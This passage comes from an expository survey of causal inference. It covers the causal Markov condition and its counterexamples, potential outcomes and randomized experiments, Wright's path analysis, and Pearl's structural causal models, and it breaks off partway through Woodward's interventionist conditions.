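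since P(x) P(y | x) and P(y) P(x | y) are both equal to P(x, y), and the same holds for y and z. Any probabilities that one of these graphs can generate, the others can generate too, so no amount of data on these variables will tell them apart. Their practical consequences differ, however. Changing X affects Z in the first chain but not in the fork. The fork is also the pattern from which Reichenbach hoped to read the direction of causation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that he should have looked to colliders.

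Thomas Verma and Pearl worked out the general rule. If there are no hidden common causes, two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not linked to each other. The kidney-stone graph links every pair of its three variables, so it implies no independences. Those links can be directed in six ways without creating a cycle, and the hospital's counts fit all six graphs equally well.

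### Counterexamples and replies

Nancy Cartwright's main counterexample to the Markov condition is an imaginary factory that makes a chemical for treating sewage. The process succeeds 80% of the time, purely by chance, and whenever it succeeds, it also releases a pollutant. Once the process has started, the chemical and the pollutant occur together with probability 0.8, but if they were independent, the probability would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Neither causes the other, so the Markov condition requires them to be independent given their common cause, and they are not.

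Glymour replied that nobody has found such a factory. This is a good reply if the Markov condition is a generalization about the world, but not if it is part of the meaning of "cause". Pearl would expect a further difference between the runs that succeed and those that fail, such as a variation in temperature, because he believes large-scale systems are deterministic. He and Verma proved that the condition holds if each variable is determined by its direct causes and an error term, and the error terms are independent. In the factory, a variation in temperature would be a hidden common cause, and including it in the graph would restore the condition. The nearest real cases come from quantum mechanics, where measurements on two distant particles can be perfectly anticorrelated although no local common cause screens them off.

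Hausman and Woodward (1999) tried in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* to derive the condition from the idea that causes are means of manipulating their effects. Roughly, once the direct causes of X are held fixed, any remaining variation in X resembles a small intervention, so if Y varied with it, X would be a cause of Y. Cartwright (2006) replied in *From metaphysics to method* that the proof is invalid. She added that its premise is that any relation that passes a certain test is causal, rather than that causes can be used to manipulate their effects.

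Spirtes and colleagues also defend the condition on the grounds that randomized trials depend on it. If a coin toss decides who gets a drug, and recovery is correlated with the drug, researchers conclude that the drug affects recovery. In doing so, they assume that two things with no causal connection are independent. This is a strong argument for that part of the condition, but the factory example challenges a different part, the claim that common causes always screen off their effects from each other.

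The philosopher Elliott Sober attacked the part that trials rely on. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen for centuries, so years with high seas tend to have expensive bread, yet there is no reason to think that either causes the other or that they share a cause. The usual reply is that successive years are not independent draws from a fixed distribution, since each year's sea level is close to the last. The correlation in the records therefore doesn't estimate a correlation between probabilities, which is the only kind the principle covers. The reply seems right, but a strict version of it would also exclude Reichenbach's own example of a theatre company, because an actor who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow. Researchers with data over time must first model the trends, and Granger restricted his definitions to series without trends.

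Faithfulness has weaker support than the Markov condition. Exact cancellation would be very unlikely if causal strengths were random, but some systems are built to cancel disturbances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives the example of a gene that produces a protein and also suppresses another gene that produces the same protein. The presence of the protein may then be statistically independent of the first gene, even though that gene produces it. The encyclopedia treats faithfulness as a methodological rule that, other things equal, a graph that explains an independence is preferable to one that merely permits it. With a limited sample, an algorithm can go as badly wrong when influences nearly cancel as when they cancel exactly.

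### How much the assumptions buy

Without causal assumptions, observational data almost never determine the effects of interventions, as a later theorem about structural causal models showed. But Pearl proved in 1988 that the probabilities determine a single graph if the time order of the variables is known, every combination of their values has a nonzero probability, there are no hidden common causes, and the graph satisfies the Markov condition with no superfluous arrows. The direct causes of each variable are then the smallest set of earlier variables that screens it off from the other earlier ones. This comes close to what Reichenbach and Suppes wanted. The method also selects one of the six kidney-stone graphs, because a stone has its size before anyone chooses an operation. But "no hidden common causes" is itself a causal assumption, and in that hospital the surgeon's experience may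 be a hidden common cause.

If hidden common causes are possible, the collider pattern still shows that Y causes neither X nor Z, but it no longer shows that X and Z cause Y. One unseen factor might influence both X and Y, and another might influence both Y and Z.

With a fourth variable, we can again infer that one thing causes another. Suppose that the bell is unreliable, that a dog often barks when it rings, and that once we know whether the bell rang, knowing how the coins landed doesn't help us predict the barking. The barking can't cause the ringing, since it would then be independent of the coins until we took the bell into account. A hidden visitor also can't be both ringing the bell and exciting the dog. If one were, then when the bell rang, two tails would make it more likely that the visitor had rung it, and so that the dog had barked. If the Markov condition and faithfulness hold,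 the ringing must therefore cause the barking. A computer could infer this from a table of the four variables, without experiments or information about time.

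## The view that a causal effect is what a randomized experiment measures

In the 1920s, statisticians who worked on farm experiments gave causal claims a measurable meaning without a theory of causation. They asked a narrower question than Reichenbach and Suppes later did, such as how much more a field would yield with manure than without it. The answer is the difference between two yields of the same field in the same season, only one of which will ever exist. The statisticians found that they could estimate the average of such differences by drawing lots to decide which plots got manure, and one tradition of statistics defines "the effect" as that average.

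### Potential yields

Jerzy Neyman expressed the comparison mathematically in a Polish paper, *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (Splawa-Neyman, 1923). He imagined an urn for each crop variety, with one ball for each plot of the field. Each ball shows what he called a potential yield, the yield the variety would give on that plot. Drawing a plot's ball from one urn makes the balls for that plot vanish from the other urns, because a farmer can't sow two varieties in the same place.

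Statisticians now speak of potential outcomes. If Yᵢ(1) is the yield of plot i with manure and Yᵢ(0) is its yield without, the effect of the manure on that plot is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). Here is an invented field of six plots, three of which receive manure:

| Plot | Yield with manure | Yield without manure | Effect | What the farmer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 | +2 | 20 (manure) |
| 2 | 20 | 15 | +5 | 15 (none) |
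| 3 | 17 | 15 | +2 | 15 (none) |
| 4 | 13 | 9 | +4 | 13 (manure) |
| 5 | 9 | 10 | −1 | 10 (none) |
| 6 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 11 (manure) |
| Average | 15 | 13 | +2 | 14.7 (manure), 13.3 (none) |

The farmer sees only the last column, which has one yield for each plot, so he can't see any of the effects. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. He also saw an advantage in defining effects this way. The effect of manure on plot 2 is +5 whatever else anyone has recorded, whereas a cause in Suppes's or Granger's sense stops counting as one if somebody finds another variable that accounts for the correlation.

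There are two ways around the problem. Someone who flicks a light switch assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because it was dark a moment ago. Holland called this the scientific solution. Nobody can test the assumption it relies on. Plots, patients and schoolchildren vary too much for such assumptions, so the statistical solution is to estimate the average effect instead of individual effects.

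Suppose the farmer draws lots to decide which three plots get manure. Let Zᵢ be 1 if plot i gets it and 0 if not. The difference between the average yields of the two groups is

D = ⅓ Σ Zᵢ Yᵢ(1) − ⅓ Σ (1 − Zᵢ) Yᵢ(0).

The potential yields are fixed numbers, so only the Zᵢ depend on the draw. Each plot has a chance of ½ of getting manure, so Zᵢ and 1 − Zᵢ both average ½ over all possible draws. The average of D is therefore

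E[D] = ⅙ Σ Yᵢ(1) − ⅙ Σ Yᵢ(0) = ⅙ Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)],

which is the average effect. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. The derivation uses no information about soil or drainage, and it allows the effect to differ from plot to plot.

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth. There are 20 ways to choose three plots out of six. The differences they produce average exactly 2, but range from −5 to 9, and six have the wrong sign.

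The argument also works only for averages. If half the patients in each group of a trial recover, the drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and stop everyone else from recovering. Neyman met this limit when calculating the likely error of D. The error depends on how closely the two potential yields of a plot are correlated, which nobody can measure without seeing both. He advised assuming a perfect correlation and accepted that this could overstate the error.

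### Fisher's reasons for drawing lots

Neyman's urns were a device for calculation, whereas Ronald Fisher argued that experimenters should actually draw lots. According to Senn's *Randomisation in Clinical Trials* (2026), others had randomized experiments as early as 1884, but Fisher was the first to connect the practice to a theory of statistical inference. *Fisher's ideas and the design of field experiments in agronomy* (2026) traces that theory from a 1925 handbook to a 1926 paper and a second book in 1935.

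In the 1926 paper, Fisher asked what reason there is to think that a manured acre would not have yielded more than its neighbour even without the manure. An experimenter can answer by comparing the difference between the acres with the differences among plots that had the same treatment. The comparison is fair only if plots treated alike are no closer together, and no more similar in any other way, than plots treated differently. Assigning treatments in a regular pattern may violate this condition, but assigning them by lot avoids any systematic violation.

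William Gosset, of the Guinness brewery, preferred to spread the treatments over the field in a deliberate pattern. Deaton and Cartwright, in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, think Gosset was right that his patterns gave more precise estimates, but that Fisher won because randomization gives a sound basis for judging whether a result is due to chance. Fisher also recovered much of the lost precision by *blocking*, or drawing lots only within groups of similar plots. If the farmer pairs plots 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6, and tosses a coin within each pair, the possible differences still average 2 but range only from −0.7 to 4.7.

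Fisher's best-known example comes from *The Design of Experiments* (1935). A woman says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. The experimenter prepares eight cups, four of each kind, presents them in random order and asks her to pick out the four that had the milk first. The number of ways to choose four cups from eight is

(8 × 7 × 6 × 5) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 70,

and only one of them is right. If she can't taste the difference, her choice has nothing to do with the random order, so her chance of getting every cup right is 1 in 70, or 1.4%. Getting three of the four right would prove little, because a guesser does at least that well 17 times in 70. The experimenter doesn't need to know anything about how people taste tea, since these probabilities come entirely from the shuffling.

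The same test works for the field. If manure made no difference to any plot, each plot would have given the same yield whichever draw came up. The farmer can then calculate the difference for each of the 20 possible draws and see how unusual the actual one is. Senn uses this reasoning to check small drug trials. Ten patients can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, so he distrusts any calculation that puts the chance of a difference as large as the one observed, in either direction, below 2 in 252.

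Fisher's test tests the hypothesis that the treatment affects nobody. Neyman wanted to test whether the *average* effect is zero, which would also be true of a drug that helps half the patients and harms the other half by the same amount. They argued about this at the Royal Statistical Society in 1935. Neyman said that if the averages were equal, the effects on individual field plots were of only academic interest. Fisher replied that his test might be foolish, but that he had designed it to detect any effect at all. Both valued randomization, and *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) quotes Neyman's opinion that it was among Fisher's most valuable achievements.

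### One outcome for each treatment

The symbol Yᵢ(1) makes sense only if plot i has a single yield with manure. Interference between plots would make this false. If rain washes manure downhill, a plot's yield depends on whether the farmer manured the plots above it. Each of the six plots could then have 2⁶ = 64 potential yields, one for each way of treating the whole field. Hidden versions of the treatment cause a similar problem. If some of the manure is fresh and some is old, "with manure" describes two different conditions. Donald Rubin called the assumption that neither problem occurs the *stable unit treatment value assumption*, or SUTVA.

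Random assignment does not ensure that SUTVA holds, and SUTVA may fail when a treatment that succeeded in a trial is used more widely. Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials*, mention a trial of fertilizer among a sample of farmers. Those who use it may earn more because they grow more. If all farmers use it, the larger harvest can lower the price so much that they earn less.

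### Data without a lottery

Neyman's paper went largely unnoticed at first. *The causal foundations of applied probability and statistics* (2020) finds potential outcomes in leading statistics journals by the 1930s, but dates their wide adoption to the 1980s. *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (Rubin, 1974) took an important step by applying the idea to data that did not come from experiments. Two years earlier, *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Experimental and Observational Studies* (Rubin, 1972) had recommended randomization whenever possible, but concluded that carefully controlled nonrandomized data were reasonable and necessary in many cases.

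In any study, the difference between the average outcomes of the two groups has two parts:

E[Y(1) | treated] − E[Y(0) | untreated]
= E[Y(1) − Y(0) | treated] + {E[Y(0) | treated] − E[Y(0) | untreated]}.

The first part is the average effect on the treated units. The part in braces is the difference the groups would have shown even without the treatment. In a randomized experiment, this difference averages zero over all possible draws.

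In the kidney-stone data it is far from zero. If stone size is the only confounder, the patients who had open surgery would have had a success rate of 73% with the keyhole operation, since most of them had large stones, whereas the patients who had the keyhole operation had a success rate of 83%. This ten-point difference turns a benefit of about five percentage points from open surgery into an apparent loss of about five.

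To calculate the 73%, one has to assume that among patients with stones of the same size, the choice of operation was unrelated to their potential outcomes. It is as if the doctors had tossed a coin within each size group. If T is the treatment and X the stone size, the assumption is

(Y(0), Y(1)) independent of T, given X.

Each size group must also include patients who had each operation, which researchers can check. They cannot check the independence assumption, because it concerns outcomes that never happened. It may be false if the experienced surgeon operated on particular kinds of patients.

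### No causation without manipulation

Holland argued, controversially, that a cause must be something that could in principle be a treatment in an experiment, even if the experiment would be unethical or impractical. Under the definition, an effect is a difference between a unit's outcomes under two treatments, so the unit must be capable of receiving either. He and Rubin summarized this view in the motto "no causation without manipulation".

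Holland considered three explanations of why a student did well in an exam. "Because her teacher coached her" is causal, since the teacher could have chosen not to coach her. "Because she is a woman" is not causal, and can mean only that women did better than men. He was unsure about "because she studied". An experimenter could stop her from studying, but that would be done to her, like the coaching, rather than chosen by her.

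He saw the same difficulty in the dispute about smoking. In 1957 Fisher suggested that genetic differences might lead some people both to smoke and to get lung cancer, which would make smoking a sign of a person's constitution. His opponents pointed out that cancer rates rise with the amount people smoke and are lower among those who quit. Holland took these replies to show that people can smoke more or less, and can stop. That makes smoking a possible cause, but it does not refute Fisher, since people who quit may differ genetically too.

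Under Holland's rule, race and sex cannot be causes because they are attributes. The page *Causes* quotes his later formula that causes are "experiences that units undergo and not attributes that they possess". Yet people reasonably ask whether an employer rejected someone because of her race. Researchers can study this by sending employers identical applications under randomly assigned names that suggest different races. They thereby manipulate the employer's belief about the applicant. Such an experiment can detect discrimination by employers, but it leaves out any earlier effect of race on the applicant's schooling or career. Similarly, *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions* (De Lara, 2023) shows that the effect of sex on a job application depends on whether one imagines the applicant's work experience changing too.

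Holland was therefore right that "the effect of race" is unclear until someone says what would change, but an unclear phrase may have several meanings rather than none. In *Causation and Manipulation*, Greiner asks whether researchers keep to the motto, which is hard to do consistently. Holland denied that a pupil's achievement could affect her choice of secondary school, because he couldn't see how achievement could be a treatment. But a teacher can raise her achievement by coaching her, and she might then choose a different school. The motto helps make a causal question precise, but it is a poor test of whether something is a cause.

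### What trials establish

Deaton and Cartwright argue that people expect too much of randomized trials. Their examples include a manual from two development banks, which states that randomization eliminates all other explanations, so the estimated impact is the true one. This confuses the average over all possible draws with the one draw that took place. Suppose the lots give manure to plots 1, 2 and 3. The groups then differ by 9, of which 3 comes from the manure and 6 from the better soil. Deaton and Cartwright compare an unbiased estimate to an archer who misses two feet to the left half the time and two feet to the right the other half.

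Defenders of trials reply that statisticians already take this into account. *Indefinite irrelevance* (Senn 2013) points out that the theory does not require the groups to be balanced. The usual margin of error allows for imbalance and would be wrong if everything were balanced. Deaton and Cartwright accept this. Maziarz goes further and argues that randomization does balance the influence of confounders in a statistical sense. In his later paper, Senn says each side is partly right. Averages over possible draws are a good guide to unobserved factors, but an analyst who can see that all the manure went on the best soil should adjust for it.

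The margin of error may be wrong too, especially if a few people respond far more strongly than the rest. Deaton and Cartwright report that Young (2017) applied Fisher's kind of test to 53 economics papers based on trials. For 30 to 40% of the individual results that the papers had called significant, he could not reject the hypothesis that the treatment affected nobody. The groups can also become different after random assignment. In a large trial of hormone therapy, nearly half the women taking hormones discovered which group they were in, but few of those taking the placebo did. *Twenty-six assumptions that have to be met* (Cook 2018) lists the conditions a single trial must meet to deserve the name "gold standard".

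Randomizing can also harm patients. In the 1970s, doctors developed a machine that supplied oxygen to newborn babies with a dangerous lung condition, and mortality fell from 80% to 20%. In a first trial, the one baby who had the conventional treatment died and the 11 who had the new one lived. The doctors still considered a standard trial necessary. In that trial, four of the ten babies who had the conventional treatment died, and all nine who had the new one lived. Deaton and Cartwright regard this as an extreme case of ignoring what people already know.

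Commentators on Deaton and Cartwright's article agreed with much of it but still preferred trials. Etsuji Suzuki and Tyler VanderWeele wrote that other methods have the same problems as trials and more of their own. Imbens, in *Comments On*, was "more sanguine" about how economists use trials. Raudenbush (2018), in *On randomized experimentation in education*, also accepted many of the article's points, but held that other studies are credible only as far as they approximate random assignment. Deaton and Cartwright asked why anyone would want to imitate a method that sometimes puts all the treated plots on one side of the field. This seems to miss the point, because a study without randomization should imitate the lack of any connection between treatment and potential outcomes, not the bad luck of a particular draw.

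Their strongest criticism is about applying a trial's results elsewhere. The average effect in a trial is for the people who took part, and it depends on conditions that may be absent in other places. Paying parents to send their children to school, for example, can't work where there are no schools. Deaton and Cartwright cite 29 estimates of the effect of such payments on attendance, which range from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38. Senn agrees that a trial can show how a treatment will work in general use only under strong assumptions, which are plausibly false.

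For the people in the trial, however, the average effect has a definite meaning without any theory of why the treatment works, so later formalisms can be checked against it. In Pearl's notation, the success rate among patients assigned to surgery by a coin toss is an estimate of P(success | do(surgery)), and a formula that derives this quantity from other data must give the same number, apart from chance error. In the kidney-stone data, weighting the success rates for each stone size by its share of all 700 patients gives 83% for open surgery and 78% for the keyhole operation, which reverses the ranking in the hospital's totals. If these figures are wrong, a randomized trial among similar patients could show it.

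## The view that causes are mechanisms written as equations

A randomized trial can measure an effect even if nobody knows how the treatment works. Another tradition starts from assumptions about how things work. Its followers write an equation for each variable, with the variable's direct causes on the right-hand side, and calculate effects from the equations. The geneticist Sewall Wright began this tradition with a study of guinea pigs.

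### Wright's path diagrams

Around 1920, Wright was studying spotted guinea pigs at the US Department of Agriculture. He wanted to know how much of the difference between their coats came from heredity and how much from the environment. He could not work this out from correlations alone. Littermates look alike, but they have the same parents and developed in the same womb, so either heredity or environment could explain the resemblance.

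Dong (2024), in *Wright’s path analysis*, reconstructs his solution. Wright drew arrows to each animal's coat pattern from three causes: its heredity H, the environment E that it shared with its littermates before birth, and everything else, D, which he thought was mostly irregularity in development. Further arrows traced heredity back to each parent:

parent's heredity → germ cell → H → coat pattern.

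Each arrow has a *path coefficient*. Call the coefficients in this chain b, a and h, in that order, and those of the arrows from E and D to the coat e and d. A path coefficient is the standard deviation the effect would have if only that cause varied, divided by the standard deviation it actually has. Its square is the cause's share of the variance, so if the three causes are independent,

h² + e² + d² = 1.

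Wright calculated the correlation between two variables by multiplying the coefficients along each path that connects them and adding up the products. A path could not go forwards along one arrow and then backwards along another. This rule excludes paths through colliders, so Wright had part of what Pearl later called d-separation.

Three paths connect the coats of two littermates: one through the father, one through the mother and one through the shared environment. The correlation is therefore

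habbah + habbah + ee = ½h² + e²,

because Mendel's laws make a² and b² equal to ½ if the animals mate at random. Only one path connects a parent's coat to its offspring's, and its product is hbah, or ½h². Both correlations can be measured, which gives three equations for three unknowns. In a randomly mated stock, Wright attributed 42.2% of the variation to heredity and 57.5% to irregular development. That leaves 0.3% for the shared environment. By his equations, these shares correspond to a correlation of 0.211 between parent and offspring and 0.214 between littermates, and the tiny difference between the two is the contribution of the womb.

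### Niles's objection

Henry Niles, a follower of Karl Pearson, attacked the method in the journal *Genetics* in 1922. He repeated Pearson's argument that causation is not distinct from correlation because nobody has proved that the laws of nature are necessary. He also argued, more specifically against Wright, that nobody could set up in advance a simple diagram that truly represents how several variables act on each other. He said the causes in the diagram have causes too, and tracing them back means including the whole universe without ever reaching a logical stopping place.

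Niles also used Wright's method to derive path coefficients that are mathematically impossible. But he had left the arrowheads off his diagrams, which he later blamed on a draughtsman. Without arrowheads, nobody can tell which paths to include in the equations, and as Dong points out, Niles got the equations wrong.

*Causal Modeling and the Origins of Path Analysis* (Denis and Legerski, 2006) quotes Wright's reply that he had never made the "preposterous claim" that his theory was a general formula for deducing causes. He combined correlations with causal knowledge he already had, rather than deriving causes from correlations. For the guinea pigs, this knowledge was Mendel's account of inheritance. Where such knowledge was uncertain, he could still use the method to work out what a causal hypothesis implied.

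Wright gave a weaker answer about where a diagram may stop, saying only that isolating part of the universe works well enough in practice. Dong gives the justification that Wright lacked, which is that a diagram may stop wherever the remaining outside influences on its variables are independent of each other. That independence is a further assumption, and it can be false.

Even some sympathetic readers, including the future US vice president Henry Wallace, could not see how the method differed from ordinary regression. *Statistical Methods in Biology* (Wright, 1931) explained the difference using the psychologist Barbara Burks's data on children's IQs. About 100 of the children lived with their own parents and 200 had been adopted as babies. A regression of the child's IQ on the parents' IQ and the quality of the home gives the home a coefficient of +0.35 for the adopted children and −0.13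 for the others. Wright thought both equations gave the best predictions the data allowed. But if the coefficients were effects, a good home would raise the IQs of adopted children and slightly lower those of children living with their own parents.

The regression treats the parents' IQ as a cause of the child's IQ. Wright's diagram instead treated it as correlated with two causes of the child's IQ, the home and, for children living with their own parents, the child's heredity. The diagram for those children had five unknown coefficients but gave only four equations, so it had no unique solution. Wright thought the method had the merit of making this obvious. He obtained a fifth equation by assuming that homes affect both groups of children similarly, and the contradiction disappeared. His estimates for children living with their own parents therefore depend on this assumption as well as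 on the data.

Denis and Legerski conclude from this history that path analysis is no more causal than regression, and that researchers should stop calling it causal. They are right that the causes don't come from the algebra. But the causal diagram determined which equations Wright had to solve, and someone who ignored the meaning of the arrows would have no reason to prefer his equations to the regression.

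### Replacing an equation

Wright's coefficients divide up the variation that already exists, but a government considering a new policy wants to know what would happen if it changed something. In 1943 the economist Trygve Haavelmo interpreted an economic equation as a claim about a hypothetical experiment, in which someone controls the variables on the right and observes the one on the left. He modified the equations to predict the effect of a policy. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold made this step more explicit and called it "wiping out" an equation.

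Suppose a model of the bread market has two equations. The first gives the price from costs and demand, and the second gives the amount people buy from the price and their incomes. If the government fixes the price, the first equation no longer holds. An economist can replace it with the official price and keep the second, provided shoppers respond to an official price as they would to the same price set by bakers. Pearl recalled that a slide Peter Spirtes showed at a congress in 1991 made him see that setting a variable from outside corresponds, in a graph, to removing the arrows that point into it and keeping the others.

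Pearl's structural causal model, or SCM, combines the diagrams with the replaceable equations. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as a set of four things:

- U, the background variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- V, the variables that the model explains;
- F, a set of functions, one for each variable in V;
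- P(U), a probability distribution over the background variables.

Each function gives a variable its value from its direct causes, or "parents", paᵢ, and its own background factors uᵢ:

vᵢ := fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ).

The sign := comes from programming, where it means "calculate the right-hand side and assign the result to the left". Unlike an ordinary equals sign, it has a direction. Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, suggests choosing the direction by asking which variable responds to the other. Smoke responds to fire, since putting out the fire stops the smoke but clearing the smoke doesn't put out the fire. The functions can have any form, whereas Wright's had to be linear.

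The intervention do(x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions and P(U) unchanged. The potential outcome Yₓ(u) is the value of Y that the altered equations give for a unit with background factors u. Neyman and Rubin started from potential outcomes, but in an SCM they are calculated from the mechanisms.

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary disease to which a quarter of the population is naturally resistant. A drug saves everyone who is resistant and kills everyone else. Without the drug, 70% of resistant people and 30% of the others survive. Nobody can see who is resistant, but 95% of resistant people have high blood pressure and nobody else does. Doctors give the drug to 90% of people with high blood pressure and 10% of people without it.

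In this population, 74% of the people who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. To find out what the drug does, one replaces the equation that describes the doctors' habits. If everyone takes the drug, only the resistant quarter survive. If nobody takes it, the survival rate is

0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.40.

The drug therefore lowers survival from 40% to 25%. It looks beneficial because the doctors mostly give it to resistant people.

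### Adjusting for the right variables

This calculation used the complete equations, which researchers seldom know. For many questions they need only the graph and the observed probabilities. If the background factors are independent, the causal Markov condition holds, and the probabilities in the kidney-stone graph split into one factor for each variable. With s for stone size, t for treatment and r for the result,

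P(s, t, r) = P(s) P(t | s) P(r | s, t).

The middle factor describes how doctors choose an operation. An intervention replaces that choice, so this factor drops out:

P(s, r | do(t)) = P(s) P(r | s, t).

Adding up over the stone sizes gives the *adjustment formula*,

P(r | do(t)) = Σₛ P(r | s, t) P(s).

This is the weighting by stone size that gave 0.83 for open surgery and 0.78 for the keyhole operation, now derived from the graph.

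Now suppose again that the third variable is infection, i, which the operation causes. The graph then gives

P(t, i, r) = P(t) P(i | t) P(r | i, t).

Removing P(t) and summing over i leaves P(r | t), the ordinary success rate among patients who had operation t, which is higher for the keyhole operation. Adjusting for infection would be wrong because it would assign the same infection rate to both operations.

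If the background factors are independent, it is always enough to adjust for the direct causes of the treatment, but researchers may not have measured them. Pearl's *back-door criterion* identifies substitutes. A set Z of variables is sufficient for estimating the effect of X on Y if

- no variable in Z is an effect of X, and
- Z blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X.

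Pearl's example is a sprinkler that makes a pavement slippery. The season influences both the sprinkler and the rain, each of which wets the pavement, and the wet pavement is slippery. One can adjust for the season, which is the sprinkler's only direct cause. If nobody recorded the season, adjusting for rain works equally well, because the only back-door path passes through it:

sprinkler ← season → rain → wet → slippery.

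Adjusting for wetness would wrongly make the sprinkler seem to have no effect, because equally wet pavements are equally slippery whether or not a sprinkler is running nearby. In some graphs, no set of measured variables meets the criterion. Researchers can then use the do-calculus, which sometimes yields a different kind of formula.

### Calculating a counterfactual

One can also use a complete SCM to work out what would have happened to particular people. In the imaginary population, 48.3% of people went without the drug and died. Calculating how many of them the drug would have saved takes three steps.

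1. Use what happened to update the probabilities of the background factors. Resistant people who went without the drug and died make up 1.05% of the population. They are therefore 1.05/48.3, or 2.2%, of the people in question.
2. Replace the equation for treatment so that these people take the drug.
3. Calculate the outcome from the altered equations and the updated probabilities. Only resistant people survive the drug, so it would have saved 2.2%.

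The first step distinguishes this from predicting the effect of an intervention. The drug would save 25% of a random sample, but going without it and dying are both evidence that a person was not resistant. No experiment could check the answer directly, because nobody can give the drug to people who have already died.

### The ladder of causation

Pearl arranges these questions on a "ladder of causation" with three levels, which the drug illustrates:

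| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | How many of the people who took the drug survived? | 74% |
| Intervention | How many people would survive if everyone took it? | 25% |
| Counterfactual | How many of those who died without it would have survived with it? | 2.2% |

An SCM determines the answers at every level, but the answers at one level usually don't determine those above it. For example, if half the patients in each group of a drug trial recover, the result fits both an SCM in which the drug does nothing and one in which it reverses every patient's outcome. Yet a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it in the first model but not in the second.

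Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this is the normal situation. In some SCMs, the observational probabilities determine the effects of all interventions, meaning that every other SCM with the same observational probabilities gives the same effects. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* shows that such models have measure zero among all SCMs. Roughly, someone who picked an SCM at random would have no chance of getting one. The same is true of models in which the effects of interventions determine all counterfactuals. More data or computing power cannot help, because the rival models produce all the same lower-level data. The theorem makes Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out" precise.

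The theorem applies even to records of a randomized trial. Their frequencies do estimate effects, but someone who had only the table of results could not tell that a coin had decided who got the treatment. The theorem is also compatible with learning from statistics that a bell makes a dog bark, because that inference relied on faithfulness, an assumption about causes that excludes other models that would fit the table equally well.

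### Freedman's criticism

If SCMs can yield causal conclusions only from causal assumptions, their users need reasons for those assumptions. Denis and Legerski quote Burks, who wrote in 1928 that path analysis was limited by "the rarity with which we have actual knowledge of causal relations". Sociologists nevertheless adopted path analysis in the 1960s, using it to estimate, for example, how much a man's career depends on his education and how much on his father's occupation.

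From the 1980s the statistician David Freedman argued that researchers rarely justified the equations in such studies. The researchers assumed that effects were linear, coefficients were the same for everyone and errors were independent. They also needed the equations to stay the same if someone intervened. A good fit to the data would not show this, since the data came from a society in which nobody had intervened. Wright could derive some of his coefficients from Mendel's laws, but sociologists had no comparable theory of how schooling leads to jobs.

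Freedman preferred the way John Snow had investigated cholera in London in the 1850s. Two companies supplied water to houses in the same streets, and one of them drew its water from a part of the Thames polluted by sewage. Snow went door to door to find out which company supplied the houses where people had died. He counted 315 deaths per 10,000 houses for the company with the polluted water and 37 for the other. His argument needed very little statistics because the two companies' customers were otherwise very similar. When Pearl presented his causal diagrams to statisticians in 1995, Freedman welcomed them as a clearer way to discuss causal assumptions, but thought the next step must be to test those assumptions.

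Pearl answers in part that his methods do not require the equations Freedman attacked. The adjustment formula is the same whatever the functions are, so it does not assume that effects are linear or equal for everyone. Pearl also argues that all causal conclusions from observational data need causal assumptions, and that a graph displays these assumptions so that others can dispute them. Some of them can be tested. For example, the sprinkler graph implies that rain and the sprinkler are independent given the season, which data could refute.

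This answers Freedman's complaint about linear equations but not his complaint about evidence. The kidney-stone graph, for example, implies no independence that the hospital's records could refute. Other graphs do imply independences that data can test, but by the causal hierarchy theorem, passing those tests does not generally establish what an intervention would do. The theorem supports both Pearl's view that every method needs causal assumptions and Freedman's view that a good fit does not justify them. The justification has to come from outside the data being analysed, as it did for Wright, who knew from Mendel's breeding experiments how parents pass on their heredity.

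## The view that causes are means of intervention, and the charge of circularity

Interventionists hold that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. They think experiments like Mendel's on heredity, in which he chose which plants to cross and saw what grew, show what "cause" means as well as providing evidence about causes. Many statisticians and scientists found this view obvious, but most philosophers resisted it as circular, since to intervene on something is to cause it to change. James Woodward gave the view its most detailed defence in a 2003 book.

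### Causes as means to an end

In an earlier version of the view, which Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993, A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. To test whether a falling barometer causes storms, one asks how probable a storm would be if somebody freely chose to push the needle down. Menzies and Price called this an *agent probability*. It is no higher than the ordinary probability of a storm, so a falling barometer does not cause storms.

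They argued that this definition was not circular, because everybody has direct experience from an early age of doing one thing and thereby achieving another. People can therefore learn what "bringing about" means from examples, before they have any general idea of causation.

But nobody has experience of bringing about an earthquake. Menzies and Price answered that friction between continental plates still counts as the cause of the 1989 San Francisco earthquake because the situation resembles one that people can control, such as a seismologist's model of moving plates. Woodward objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* that a small model may look right and still leave out processes that matter only at full size. The model has to resemble the earth in having the same causes at work, so the resemblance can't be defined without already using the idea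 of causation.

Woodward also argues that freedom is the wrong requirement. An experimenter could read the air pressure and freely choose to set the needle to match it. Storms would then still follow a low needle, although the needle does not cause them. Or a doctor could freely give patients a useless drug, and they could recover because they expected to. Price later replied that the agency theory is closer to Woodward's than Woodward believes, but granted that it lacked some elements Woodward rightly stressed.

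### Woodward's conditions

Woodward defines an intervention by its causal connections, whether or not a person carries it out. Suppose that a process I changes X, and we want to know whether X causes Y. I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

1. I is the only cause of X, so it overrides whatever normally determines X.
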